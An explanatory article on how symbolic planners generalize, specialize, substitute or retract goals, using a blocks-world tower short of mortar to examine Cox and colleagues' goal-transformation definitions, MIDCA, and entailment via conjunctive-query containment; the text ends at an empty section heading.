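# Generalizing, specializing, substituting and retracting goals in symbolic planning: the formal definitions and what they preserve

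## Goals written as predicates, and the hierarchies they are moved along

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to one that meets a goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) traces the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot, Shakey, some autonomy. STRIPS, the planner that did most of Shakey's problem-solving, followed in 1971 at the Stanford Research Institute, and its way of describing the world is still the basis of the field.

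In the textbook planning problem, a person supplies a fixed goal, and the program revises its plan if the world changes during the work. *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning* (Cox and Veloso, 1998) argues that a planner in a changing world must often modify its goals as well as its plan. A builder who runs short of mortar, for example, can build a rougher wall, a lower wall, something else that does the same job, or nothing. Planning researchers have names for such changes, including generalization, substitution and retraction. Most of these changes seem to produce a weaker goal, but the available definitions do not always agree on what "weaker" means.

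### Atoms, states and actions

Symbolic planners describe the world with atoms. An atom is a predicate applied to objects, such as on(A,B) for "block A is on block B". A state is the set of all atoms that are true at some moment. Planners treat any atom missing from the set as false, so a state doesn't have to list the places where block A is not.

An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and effects, the atoms it adds to the state and the atoms it deletes. A standard example is the blocks world, in which a robot hand moves blocks on a table. *4 Op-blocks world* is a version of it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the field's common notation since Drew McDermott released it in 1998. The pick-up, put-down and stack actions below come from that file, whose remaining action, unstack, lifts one block off another. The mortar action is an addition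 of the kind that researchers on changing goals have made to the blocks world.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty |
| put-down(x) | holding(x) | ontable(x), clear(x), handempty | holding(x) |
| stack(x,y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y) |
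| stack-with-mortar(x,y,m) | holding(x), clear(y), mortar(m) | stable-on(x,y), clear(x), handempty | holding(x), clear(y), mortar(m) |

If the preconditions hold in a state s, performing the action gives the new state

s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add,

which means: take s, strike out the deleted atoms, put in the added ones. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) defines the step in this order, while Aiello and Georgievski add first and delete afterwards. The results differ only for an action that adds and deletes the same atom, and no action in the table does that.

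In the simplest formulation, a goal is also a set of atoms, G. A state s satisfies it when G ⊆ s, that is, when every atom of the goal is in the state. Atoms outside G may be true or false. Aiello and Georgievski give the example of a person who may be in or out of the house, with or without the keys, with the door locked or open. This gives eight states, and the goal of being out with the keys holds in two of them because it does not mention the door. A goal therefore defines a set of states, often a large one. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is taken, that ends in one of those states.

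Some formulations allow richer goals. The 2026 paper on lifted planning also allows negated atoms ("A is not on B"), and *Automated planning with ontologies under coherence update semantics (Extended Version)* (2025) allows any closed formula of first-order logic, which can include "or", "some" and "every". This matters when an agent has to accept a weaker goal. If A cannot go on D, a natural fallback is for A to be on some block, which a set of atoms about particular blocks cannot express.

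### A tower short of mortar

Suppose four blocks, A, B, C and D, stand separately on a table, and the agent has a single piece of mortar, M1. Its goal is

{stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}.

That stack is D, A, C, B from the bottom up, with mortar in each of the three joints. The initial state has ten atoms: ontable and clear for each block, handempty, and mortar(M1).

The agent can perform pick-up(A), which removes ontable(A), clear(A) and handempty and adds holding(A). It can then perform stack-with-mortar(A,D,M1), which adds stable-on(A,D), clear(A) and handempty and deletes mortar(M1). Only stack-with-mortar adds stable-on atoms, each use of it deletes a mortar atom, and no action adds one back. The agent can therefore achieve only one stable-on atom with its one piece of mortar, and the goal has three, so no plan exists.

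A little counting is enough to settle this case, but the general question is much harder. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. An agent may need a lot of computation just to learn that its goal is unreachable.

The agent could still mortar the bottom joint and stack C and B dry, which would give a tower with the blocks in the right order. But classical planning assumes that a plan either satisfies the goal or does not, so under the test G ⊆ s this tower fails just as four blocks lying on the table would. For the partly mortared tower to count as success, the agent needs a different goal, such as {stable-on(A,D), on(C,A), on(B,C)}.

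There is a wrinkle in the notation. A person would say that a block mortared onto D is obviously on D. A planner only matches symbols, and nothing in the symbol stable-on connects it with the symbol on. By the table above, the mortar action leaves a state that contains stable-on(A,D) and lacks on(A,D). The connection has to come from a domain theory, the general facts that the planner assumes in every state. For the tower one fact is enough:

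stable-on(x,y) → on(x,y).

PDDL can express such rules through derived predicates, whose atoms the planner infers from the state. Actions cannot add or remove derived atoms, as the 2025 paper on ontologies states, so on(x,y) cannot be derived while the plain stack action adds it directly. One fix is to have stack add a basic atom, such as placed(x,y), and derive on(x,y) from either placed(x,y) or stable-on(x,y). Another is to drop the rule and have the mortar action add both on(x,y) and stable-on(x,y). With either fix, a mortared block counts as being on the block beneath it.

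### Four hierarchies

To find a fallback for the goal stable-on(A,D), an agent needs some record of which goals are similar to it. These records are usually hierarchies of predicates and of the objects or values that can fill their arguments.

PDDL has one of them built in. As *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes it, a PDDL domain contains a hierarchy of types alongside its predicates and actions. Types restrict which objects can fill an argument place. *HyperTensioN*, a three-stage compiler for planning problems, has a small example:

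```
object
├── person
├── vehicle
└── position
```

With this tree an agent could move from "this truck is in Paris" to "some vehicle is in Paris", and from there to "some object is in Paris". Both of the more general goals use "some", so the goal language has to allow it. In the blocks world the only type is block, so an agent can do little generalizing by type.

PDDL has no corresponding tree for predicates, so an author who wants one has to add it. For the tower it might look like this:

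```
touching
├── on
│   └── stable-on
└── beside
```

Both trees are class hierarchies, in which each entry below the top has one parent and is a kind of that parent. For example, a truck is a kind of vehicle, and being stably on something is a way of being on it. Generalizing the goal stable-on(A,D) replaces its predicate with the parent predicate, giving on(A,D), provided the preconditions in the formal definitions hold.

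The line between a type tree and a predicate tree depends partly on the encoding, so the same change of goal could be a move in either tree. In the HyperTensioN example, the action that moves things never involves the position of a person, but the general predicate `at(object, position)` lets the planner try persons in that action. The compiler therefore splits `at` into `at-vehicle` and `at-person`, which turns a difference between argument types into a difference between predicates.

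Part-whole hierarchies look similar on paper and behave differently:

```
tower
├── base
│   ├── D
│   └── A
└── top
    ├── C
    └── B
```

Block D is a part of the tower, not a kind of tower. Whatever is true of every vehicle is true of every truck, but what is true of a whole may or may not be true of its parts. If the whole tower is painted, so is its base, but the base of a tower four blocks high is not itself four blocks high. So when an agent shrinks its goal from the tower to the base, the old goal may already include the new one or have little to do with it, depending on the predicate.

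The remaining kind is an ordered set of values. Fox and Long, in *PDDL2.1*, give a vehicle domain with three fuel levels as objects and a predicate, next, that links neighbours:

```
full ──next──> half ──next──> empty
```

An agent can move the goal fuel(truck, full) down a scale to fuel(truck, half). PDDL2.1 does not allow a number as an argument of a predicate, so a goal cannot move along a numeric scale in this way. Fox and Long hold that the world contains finitely many objects and that numbers exist only as values of those objects' attributes. They also exclude numbers as arguments because many planners list every possible action before searching, which requires the list to be finite. A goal about a quantity is instead a comparison, such as amount(jug) ≥ 5, and the agent relaxes it by lowering the 5.

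### Above, below and neither

All these structures place some things above others. The notation x ≤ y means that x is at or below y. The relation ≤ is a preorder if x ≤ x for every x, and if x ≤ z whenever x ≤ y and y ≤ z. A preorder is a partial order if x ≤ y and y ≤ x are both true only when x and y are the same thing. Two things are incomparable when neither is at or below the other.

Following the links for any number of steps, including none, gives the ordering. The fuel example lists next(full, half) and next(half, empty) but not next(full, empty), so relating full to empty takes two steps. Parent links in a tree give a partial order in the same way. For example, stable-on is below both on and touching, while stable-on and beside are incomparable.

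A preorder, unlike a partial order, can rank two different things level with each other. For example, there are eight ways to choose which of the tower's three joints get mortar. If we rank these choices by inclusion, so that one is at or below another when all its mortared joints are also mortared in the other, we get a partial order in which "bottom joint only" and "top joint only" are incomparable. If we instead rank them by how many joints have mortar, those two are tied, each at or below the other, although they are different towers. Ranking by count therefore gives a preorder that is not a partial order. The difference matters to the agent with one piece of mortar: if the two towers are tied, either will do by that measure, but if they are incomparable, the agent must find some other ground for choosing.

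### What "weaker" could mean

Almost everyone would agree that the goal on(A,D) looks weaker than stable-on(A,D), but they could give at least four different reasons, each amounting to a definition of "weaker".

The goal on(A,D) is weaker than stable-on(A,D) in a class hierarchy because its predicate is one step above stable-on. It is weaker by satisfaction because it is true in every state where stable-on(A,D) is true and in some others, so stable-on(A,D) entails on(A,D) but not the reverse. It is weaker by preference if whoever is judging prefers the mortared joint to the dry one. It is weaker by contribution if it does less for the parent goal, which is the goal that the agent adopted stable-on(A,D) to help achieve.

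The goal's atoms don't include its parent goal. Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019) argue that an agent that forms its own goal should have reasons for it, and that those reasons make it possible to monitor the goal later. For the tower, the reasons can determine whether on(A,D) is enough. If somebody wants the tower to hold a lamp in a windy yard, a dry joint may be useless. If it only has to mark the corner of a plot on a calm day, on(A,D) is enough, and the owner loses nothing when the goal moves up the hierarchy.

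## Weaker as a step up a hierarchy: the operations of Cox, Veloso and colleagues

Michael Cox and Manuela Veloso, who worked on planning at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1990s, introduced the idea that an agent can find a fallback by moving its goal along a hierarchy. Most planners of the time assumed that nothing changes during planning, and that the planner has complete information about the relevant facts and the effects of each action (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998, *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*).

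Their planner, Prodigy, did not assume that the world stays unchanged. It recorded the reasons for its choices and monitored only the features of the world that bore on them. When one of those features changed, Prodigy could alter its plan in one of three ways. If the plan was to load every package at the Pittsburgh depot and a new package turned up, it could add steps for it. If a condition that part of the plan was meant to achieve became true on its own, it could cut that part. If fog closed Pittsburgh to helicopters, it could switch to a plan it had considered earlier and set aside.

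In all three cases the planner still pursues the goal the user gave it. Cox and Veloso extend the planner so that it can also change that goal. When the world changes, in particular when resources change, it chooses goal transformations by itself and then solves the transformed problem completely. Classical planning's all-or-nothing test therefore still applies, but to the new goal.

Cox and Zhang (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, then built a graphical interface that lets users change the goals of a planning problem themselves. Users can assign resources to goals and shift goals along various dimensions when conditions change. Many users did better with this interface than with one that presents planning as a search through possible actions.

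Ten years later, Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta (2017) formalized the idea in *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems*, and the definitions below are theirs. They describe a goal transformation as a movement in a space of goals, from a goal the agent can't achieve to a similar one that it can. In their informal example, if the fighting has moved from a town centre to a place next to it, a correct plan for securing the town centre is useless, and a robust agent should change the goal as little as necessary.

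### The ten operations

The taxonomy names ten transformations. Most of the examples here come from the blocks, trucks and fuel of the previous section.

| Operation | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The predicate, up a class hierarchy | stable-on(A,D) becomes on(A,D) |
| Specialization | The predicate, down a class hierarchy | on(A,D) becomes stable-on(A,D) |
| Abstraction | The type of an argument, up a class hierarchy | "this truck is in Paris" becomes "some vehicle is in Paris" |
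| Concretion | The type of an argument, down a class hierarchy | "some object is in Paris" becomes "some vehicle is in Paris" |
| Escalation | The value of an argument, up an ordered set or number line | fuel(truck, half) becomes fuel(truck, full) |
| Erosion | The value of an argument, down an ordered set or number line | fuel(truck, full) becomes fuel(truck, half) |
| Insertion | The agenda, which gains a goal | the agent takes on the further goal clear(B) |
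| Retraction | The agenda, which loses a goal | the agent drops stable-on(B,C) |
| Substitution | The whole goal, for an equivalent one | "not both P and Q" becomes "not P or not Q" |
| Identity | Nothing | stable-on(A,D) stays as it is |

Cox and his co-authors also list part-whole hierarchies among the structures along which a goal can move, but none of the ten operations they name is a move of this kind. The taxonomy therefore allows an agent to shrink its goal from the whole tower to the base but has no name for that change.

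In the table above, generalization and abstraction are both steps up a class hierarchy, and they differ only in whether the predicate or an argument moves up. These terms can mislead readers who know other planning research, where generalizing a plan often means replacing a constant with a variable, so that "move truck1 from here to there" becomes "move any truck from here to there". Abstraction there often means changing the language itself, for example by merging the actions "move" and "load" into a single action that the original domain didn't contain.

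Part of the terminology goes back to Ryszard Michalski, who in 1993 described learning as a series of transmutations of knowledge. A learner that has seen one blue truck and concludes that all trucks are blue has generalized. Cox and his colleagues apply the same kind of operation to an agent's goals instead of its beliefs. A builder who generalizes from stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D) asks for less, whereas the learner who generalizes claims more.

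Some of the ten operations were already part of ordinary planning under other names. A planner inserts goals when it adopts an action's preconditions as subgoals, and Prodigy retracts a goal when it cuts part of a plan because a condition has come true by itself. The new operations are those that move a goal along a hierarchy or scale, and of these Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta define only generalization and specialization in full.

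### What a transformation consists of

A planning action has a name, parameters, preconditions and effects. Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta give a goal transformation the same shape:

δ = (head(δ), parameter(δ), pre(δ), res(δ))

The head is the operation's name, the parameter is the goal that it works on, pre(δ) is a set of preconditions, and res(δ) is the result. The result of an action is a new state of the world. The result of a transformation is a new goal, and the world stays as it was. If G is the set of all goals, the transformations available to an agent form a set

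Δ = {δ | δ: G → G},

that is, a set of functions that each take a goal and return a goal. Identity is the simplest member. Its tuple is (identity, g, {true}, g): it takes any goal g, it has a precondition that always holds, and it returns g. Its job is to represent the decision to leave a goal alone.

Generalization and specialization need a class hierarchy, and the three authors borrow its notation from Ralph Bergmann's work on experience management. Each class in the hierarchy CL is a triple of a name, a parent class (the "superclass") and a list of attributes. The root of the tree has no real parent, so its superclass is the marker ⊤. L is the set of leaf classes, which have no children. In the predicate tree from the previous section, the leaves are stable-on and beside.

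The two definitions, line by line:

| Line | Generalization | Specialization |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | the goal g = p(obj1, obj2) | the goal g = p(obj1, obj2) |
| pre1 | p ∈ CL, and obj1 and obj2 are objects of the right type | the same |
| pre2 | there is a p′ in CL that is the superclass of p, and p′ ≠ ⊤ | there is a p′ in CL whose superclass is p, and p′ ∉ L |
| pre3 | limitedResourcesForGoal(s, g) | surplusResourcesForGoal(s, g) |
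| Result | p′(obj1, obj2) | p′(obj1, obj2) |

To generalize stable-on(A,D), the agent first checks that stable-on is in the hierarchy and that A and D are objects of the required type. Next it finds a parent of stable-on, here on, and checks that this parent is not the marker above the root. Finally, it checks that it lacks enough resources for the goal in the current state s. If all three tests succeed, the result is on(A,D), the parent predicate with the same arguments.

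This definition is narrower than the taxonomy because its parameter is a single atom with exactly two arguments, which excludes a goal such as clear(A) and any goal made of several atoms. The resource test is named but not defined, so the designer of each agent has to decide what counts as a shortage. The test also applies only to the old goal. None of the preconditions checks whether the agent can achieve the new goal, or whether stable-on implies on. Both are true of the tower, but a careless designer could draw a tree in which they fail.

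### How the agent picks and applies transformations

Two functions put the transformations to work. One, called choose, goes through the set Δ and keeps the transformations whose preconditions hold:

```
choose(s, g, Δ):
    if Δ is empty, return the empty sequence
    let δ1 be the first transformation in Δ
    let rest = choose(s, g, Δ without δ1)
    if every precondition of δ1 holds, return δ1 followed by rest
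    otherwise return rest
```

The other, β (beta), takes a state and a goal and returns a goal, so its type is β: S × G → G. It also updates the agent's goal agenda:

```
beta(s, g):
    D = reverse(choose(s, g, Δ))
    if D contains an insertion, take it out; call its new goal n
    g′ = the result of applying everything left in D to g, one after another
    replace g with g′ on the agenda
    if there is an n, add n to the agenda and return (g′ and n)
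    otherwise return g′
```

With three transformations to apply, for example, β returns δ3(δ2(δ1(g))). The precondition of identity always holds, so an agent whose Δ includes identity can always apply it, and keeps its goal if no other transformation qualifies.

The agent can apply β at any point during a plan. Suppose it starts with enough mortar for a stable tower, and another agent takes the mortar after the k-th action. The first agent then applies β to the state reached after those k actions and to its current goal, stable-on(A,D), which returns on(A,D). It then replans for the new goal from that state.

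β has become a fairly standard way of stating what goal reasoning is, by which researchers mean an agent's continual deliberation about which goals to pursue. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, repeats it in his overview of the field, with null, deletion and subgoaling as sample transformations. He also explains when such a function is worth having. If a designer could write down in advance the right goal for every situation that the agent might meet, the agent would only have to look goals up, and there would be no reasoning to do. β is for worlds too rich for such a list. It also takes the current goal as an input, which a list from situations to goals does not, so what the agent wants next can depend on what it wanted before. Without that dependence there would be no sense in calling the new goal a weaker version of the old one.

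### The tower inside an agent

Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta implemented goal transformation in MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of modules for building agents. MIDCA runs two loops. The cognitive loop deals with the world in six phases: Perceive takes in observations, Interpret looks for anomalies and may create goals, Evaluate checks whether the current goals are still relevant, Intend picks the goals to pursue, Plan finds a plan for them, and Act carries out the next action. The metacognitive loop has the same general form, but its input is a record of the cognitive loop's activity (the "trace"), and its actions change the cognitive loop instead of the world.

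The authors' example is the tower from the previous section, with three stable-on atoms in its goal and one piece of mortar. It goes like this:

1. The Intend phase moves all three atoms from the pending goals to the selected goals.
2. The Plan phase looks for a plan and fails, and the trace records that there is no plan.
3. The metacognitive loop reads the trace and compares it with a hand-written expectation that planning should produce a non-empty plan. The failure counts as an anomaly.
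4. The metacognitive loop adopts a goal of its own, which is that the cognitive loop should have an achievable goal.
5. It makes a plan of one action, transform-goal, and carries it out by generalization.
6. The goal in memory becomes {on(A,D), on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}.
7. At the next pass the Intend phase selects the new goal, and the Plan phase finds a plan.

With the actions from the previous section, that plan has six steps. The agent picks up A and stacks it on D, picks up C and stacks it on A, then picks up B and stacks it on C with the mortar. This builds a tower in the right order with its top joint mortared.

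The paper also describes a way to build the same tower without the second loop. A hierarchical task network (HTN) planner breaks a large task into smaller ones by following hand-written recipes called methods. The domain designer can add a check for mortar to a method, so that the planner takes one branch when there is mortar and a dry-stacking branch when there is none. This needs no extra cycles, because the goal changes during planning, but the designer has to foresee each shortage and write a fallback for it. The metacognitive approach works with any planner and leaves an explicit record of the change, which the agent can reason about. However, the planner must first fail, or at least issue a warning, and failing can take a lot of computation.

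The HTN route also needs no class hierarchy, because the person who writes "if there is no mortar, stack dry" has chosen the fallback directly. A hierarchy is useful when nobody has anticipated the shortage and the agent must find a similar goal by a general rule.

### Getting the transformed goal out of the definitions

MIDCA reaches the goal {on(A,D), on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}. It is less clear that the definitions of generalization, choose and β do.

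Generalization takes a single atom as its parameter, so it can't apply if the current goal is the whole set of three atoms. Suppose instead that the three atoms are separate goals on the agenda, which fits how the Intend phase handles them, and that the agent calls β on each in turn.

This also fails if the agent applies the resource test literally, because the test considers only the state and one goal at a time. The goals stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A) and stable-on(B,C) each need one piece of mortar, and there is only one piece. That is enough for any one of the goals but not for all three together. Each goal therefore passes the test, identity is the only transformation that applies, and the agent ends up with the same three goals it started with.

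The published result does follow if the test compares the mortar on hand with what the whole agenda still requires:

| Call | Goal under consideration | Mortar the agenda needs | Mortar on hand | Goal after the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stable-on(A,D) | 3 | 1 | on(A,D) |
| 2 | stable-on(C,A) | 2 | 1 | on(C,A) |
| 3 | stable-on(B,C) | 1 | 1 | stable-on(B,C) |

The agent generalizes until it has enough mortar and then stops. This is probably close to the intended behavior, but it requires a resource test that takes the agenda as input, and the test in the definition takes only a state and a goal. The test should also count only the joints that the agent hasn't built yet. An agent that has already mortared A to D when its last two pieces of mortar disappear has no need to give up stable-on(A,D).

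The order in which the agent takes the goals also matters. If it had started with stable-on(B,C) and then moved on to stable-on(C,A), it would have kept the mortar for the bottom joint and finished with {stable-on(A,D), on(C,A), on(B,C)}. A set has no order and the definitions don't specify where to start, so whether the tower has a firm base or a firm top depends on the order in which somebody happened to write the goals down.

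### Problems with the definitions

The most obvious problem is in the second precondition of specialization, which requires p′ ∉ L, where p′ is the child class the goal would move down to and L is the set of leaves. Read literally, this means the agent may never specialize a goal to a leaf. But stable-on is a leaf, so an agent that has the goal on(A,D) and gets a large supply of mortar can't change the goal to stable-on(A,D), which is the move specialization ought to provide.

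This looks like a slip. In generalization, the corresponding clause, p′ ≠ ⊤, stops the agent from climbing past the root to a marker that isn't a real class. The matching clause for specialization would stop the agent from dropping below the leaves, but the printed condition stops it from reaching them. If the intended condition was p ∉ L, so that the old predicate must not be a leaf, the clause would be harmless but unnecessary, because a class with a child isn't a leaf. The simplest repair is to delete the clause. A designer could also keep it and put a dummy class beneath every real leaf, though there seems to be little reason to.

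Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta call specialization the inverse of generalization. With the leaf clause deleted, and leaving the resource tests aside, that is half true. Since every class has one parent, specializing a goal and then generalizing it always gives back the original:

generalize(specialize(g)) = g.

Generalizing first and then specializing may not restore the original goal. After generalizing on(A,D) to touching(A,D), an agent that specializes may get either on(A,D) or beside(A,D), since touching has two children. The precondition requires only that some child exists, but the result line uses p′ as if there were just one. Specialization is therefore a function from goals to goals only where every class has at most one child. Otherwise the designer must add a rule for choosing among the children.

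Applying β overwrites the old goal on the agenda, so once the agent has replaced stable-on(A,D) with on(A,D), the agenda has no record of the original. If a cart of mortar arrives later, the agent can get back to the original goal only by specializing on(A,D), and if on had several children in the hierarchy (mortared, nailed, balanced), the agent might pick the wrong one. An agent that stored its original goal separately could return to it. MIDCA's trace might serve that purpose, but the definitions of β and choose do not use it.

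The function choose keeps every transformation whose preconditions hold, and β then applies them all. Suppose a designer gives the agent generalization and a simple retraction that drops any goal for which mortar is short. When mortar is short, both apply to stable-on(A,D). The agent generalizes the goal to on(A,D), which needs no mortar, and then drops it anyway. This happens because choose tests all the preconditions against the original goal, stable-on(A,D), while β applies each transformation to the result of the previous one.

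One repair is to test each transformation just before applying it:

```
for each δ in Δ, in order:
    if every precondition of δ holds for the current g, replace g with δ(g)
```

Under this rule the agent generalizes to on(A,D), finds that the retraction no longer applies, and keeps the dry joint. If the designer had listed retraction first, the agent would still retract first, so the order of Δ would become a crude ranking of which changes to try first.

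The order is also wrong in the published version, at least as written. Choose puts each transformation in front of the ones that come after it, so the sequence it returns is already in the right order. The published β reverses that sequence, on the ground that choose turns the order of Δ around. In the example with the retraction, the agent would drop the goal first and then have nothing to generalize. For the tower this makes no difference, since only generalization and identity apply at each call, and they give the same result in either order.

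Each transformation also gets only one try per call, because choose removes it from the set after looking at it, so a single call can move a goal at most one step up the tree. One step is enough for an agent short of mortar. But suppose an agent's arm is damaged and it can now only push blocks around the table. It can achieve touching(A,D), but not on(A,D) or stable-on(A,D). To get to touching(A,D), it must call β, fail to find a plan for on(A,D), and call β again. Whether the second call changes the goal depends on whether the designer counts a working arm as a resource. If only materials count, the agent isn't short of anything for on(A,D), so it keeps a goal that it can't achieve.

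Every member of Δ is supposed to take a goal and return a goal, but insertion and retraction don't fit this type. Insertion takes nothing and returns a goal, so β has to treat it separately. β adds the new goal to the agenda as a separate entry, yet it returns the old goal and the new one joined by "and", as though they were a single goal. Retraction should remove a goal, but a function from goals to goals can't return nothing. It could return an empty goal, which every state satisfies, but then β would replace the old goal on the agenda with the empty one instead of shortening the agenda. Both operations make better sense as functions from agendas to agendas. Generalization could have that type too, and its resource test could then count the mortar that all the goals need.

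### What "weaker" comes to on this account

Cox and his colleagues usually describe one goal as more general than another, or as similar to it, and less often as weaker. Their six basic goal operations are formulation, selection, change, monitoring, delegation and achievement, and they define goal change as changing a goal to a similar one. Slides for *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations* (2021) repeat that definition four years later. Neither work measures similarity separately from the moves, so the natural reading is that a goal is similar to those a step or so away in the hierarchy.

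The class hierarchy gives an ordering of goals. For two atoms with the same arguments, p(a,b) is at or below q(a,b) when p is at or below q in the hierarchy. A goal of several atoms is at or below another when each of its atoms is at or below the corresponding atom. Each of the tower's three joints can be stable-on, on or touching, so the agent can reach 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 goals by generalizing, with the fully mortared tower at the bottom of the order and three touching atoms at the top. If the agent generalizes no further than on, it can reach eight goals, one for each choice of mortared joints.

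Four of those eight need at most one piece of mortar. One is the dry tower, which is above the other three in the hierarchy. Those three have one mortared joint each, are incomparable, and are each two steps from the original. The published goal {on(A,D), on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)} is one of them. So the hierarchy gives an agent with one piece of mortar good grounds for rejecting the dry tower, but doesn't help it decide which joint to mortar. The experiment with towers does award points for blocks and mortared joints, but the definitions of the transformations don't use those points.

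The order, and so what counts as a small change, also depends partly on which classes the designer puts in the tree. Suppose the designer adds a class clay-on between stable-on and on, for joints packed with clay. One step up from stable-on(A,D) is now clay-on(A,D), and a dry joint is two steps away instead of one, although the blocks, the actions and the mortar are the same. An agent with no clay would first change its goal to something it still couldn't achieve.

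Paredes and Ruml doubt that an agent needs separate machinery for changing goals. In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, they argue that goal reasoning is planning at more than one level, and that an on-line planner, one that plans while it acts, can easily handle scenarios that others have offered as evidence for goal reasoning. A planner above the one that stacks blocks could have the goal that a lamp stands safely in the yard. A mortared tower and a dry one would then be two possible means to that goal, and switching between them would be an ordinary plan revision. This is hard to apply to MIDCA's tower because somebody has to supply the higher goal. The agent in the example has no goal above its three stable-on atoms, so when the mortar runs out it can rely only on the tree of predicates.

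## Weaker as satisfied in more states: entailment and subsumption

On the satisfaction account, on(A,D) is weaker than stable-on(A,D) because it holds in more states. This ordering does not depend on a class hierarchy, in which on(A,D) is above stable-on(A,D) because a designer placed it there.

To make this exact, let Sat(g) be the set of states that satisfy a goal g, counting only states that obey the domain theory. Then

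g entails h when Sat(g) ⊆ Sat(h),

and h is logically weaker than g when Sat(h) also contains at least one state that Sat(g) lacks.

Since a plan ends in a state, any plan that achieves g also achieves every goal that g entails. An agent that has found no way to get A onto D need not look for a way to mortar it there.

The definition has to cover all the states that the domain theory allows, including those the agent can't reach. Suppose we counted only the states the agent can reach with its one piece of mortar. None of them satisfies the goal of a fully mortared tower, so Sat of that goal would be empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the tower goal would entail every other goal, and "A is on the table" would count as a weaker version of it.

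### A preorder with "true" at the top

Entailment is a preorder because set inclusion is one. It isn't a partial order, because two different formulas can hold in exactly the same states. Given the rule stable-on(x,y) → on(x,y), for instance, {stable-on(A,D)} and {stable-on(A,D), on(A,D)} are different sets of atoms that entail each other. If we group equivalent goals into classes, entailment between the classes is a partial order.

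Machine learning uses the same relation. In the textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a hypothesis h1 is more general than h2 if h2 implies h1, so "music" is more general than "music and not academic". The textbook calls this a partial ordering, which is right only if we treat equivalent hypotheses as one. Tom Mitchell, who developed the version-space method of concept learning in the 1970s, defined one hypothesis as more general than another if it accepts every example that the other accepts. If a hypothesis wrongly rejects an example, every more specific hypothesis rejects it too, so a learning program can rule them all out without testing each one.

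The goal "true" is at the top of the order because every state satisfies it, so an agent with this goal has nothing to do. Goals that no state satisfies, such as {on(A,B), on(B,A)}, are at the bottom and entail every goal. So if a user asks for A on B and B on A, the order doesn't help the agent choose a fallback. The user presumably wants something done with A and B, but "C is on the table" is as much a logical weakening of the request as "A is on B".

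### Goals with variables

Without a domain theory, a goal g that mentions only named objects entails another such goal h exactly when h ⊆ g. Fallback goals often need variables, as in on(A,y), which means "A is on some block". A state satisfies such a goal if we can assign an object to each variable so that every atom of the goal becomes an atom of the state.

Database researchers had already studied formulas of this kind. *Optimal Implementation of Conjunctive Queries in Relational Data Bases* (Chandra and Merlin, 1977) defines a conjunctive query as a conjunction of atoms in which some variables may be existentially quantified. One example is the query of whether there are two machine shops that each supply some part to the other. The answer is yes or no, just as a state either satisfies a goal or doesn't. If we treat a state as a database and a goal as a yes-or-no query, then g entails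 h when h is true in every database where g is true. Database researchers call this containment.

To check it, we look for a substitution θ, which replaces each variable of h with a constant or with a variable of g:

g entails h if and only if hθ ⊆ g for some substitution θ.

Pichler (2011), in *Database Theory*, gives a short proof, which carries over to goals as follows.

- Suppose hθ ⊆ g, and let s be a state that satisfies g. Some assignment σ turns g into a part of s, so gσ ⊆ s. Applying θ and then σ to h gives hθσ ⊆ gσ ⊆ s, so s satisfies h as well.
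- Suppose g entails h. Treat each variable of g as if it were the name of an object, so that g itself becomes a state. The lecture notes *Query Containment* call this the canonical database. This state satisfies g, so it must satisfy h too, and the assignment that makes h true in it is the θ we want.

The second half assumes that any set of atoms can be a state, which may be false under a domain theory. If the theory's rules only add atoms, as stable-on(x,y) → on(x,y) does, we can fix this by adding to g everything the rules imply before looking for θ.

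Let g be the fully mortared tower, {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}, and let h be {on(x,y), on(y,z)}, which asks for some stack of three blocks. The check by hand goes like this:

1. Add what the rule implies to g, which gives on(A,D), on(C,A) and on(B,C).
2. Match on(x,y) with on(A,D), so x is A and y is D. The other atom of h becomes on(D,z), but D isn't on any block in g, so this attempt fails.
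3. Match on(x,y) with on(C,A) instead, so x is C and y is A. The other atom becomes on(A,z), which matches on(A,D) if z is D.
4. Now hθ = {on(C,A), on(A,D)}, and both atoms are in the enlarged g. So g entails h.
5. For the reverse, treat x, y and z as objects. The state {on(x,y), on(y,z)} contains no stable-on atom, so h doesn't entail g.

The three-block stack is therefore logically weaker than the tower. A class hierarchy couldn't have produced it from the tower goal, because the stack goal changes predicates, drops an atom and leaves the blocks unnamed.

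Different variables in a goal may stand for the same object. Chandra and Merlin's opening example is a query with nine atoms and six variables. In blocks-world terms, it is satisfied by blocks x1, x3 and x5 that are each on all of x2, x4 and x6. Since x1, x3 and x5 can be the same block, and so can x2, x4 and x6, it is enough to find one block on another. Trying every assignment would take time proportional to n⁶ for n objects. Chandra and Merlin prove that every conjunctive query has a smallest equivalent query, unique apart from the names of its variables. Each class of equivalent goals therefore has a standard representative, at least when there is no domain theory.

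### How hard the check is

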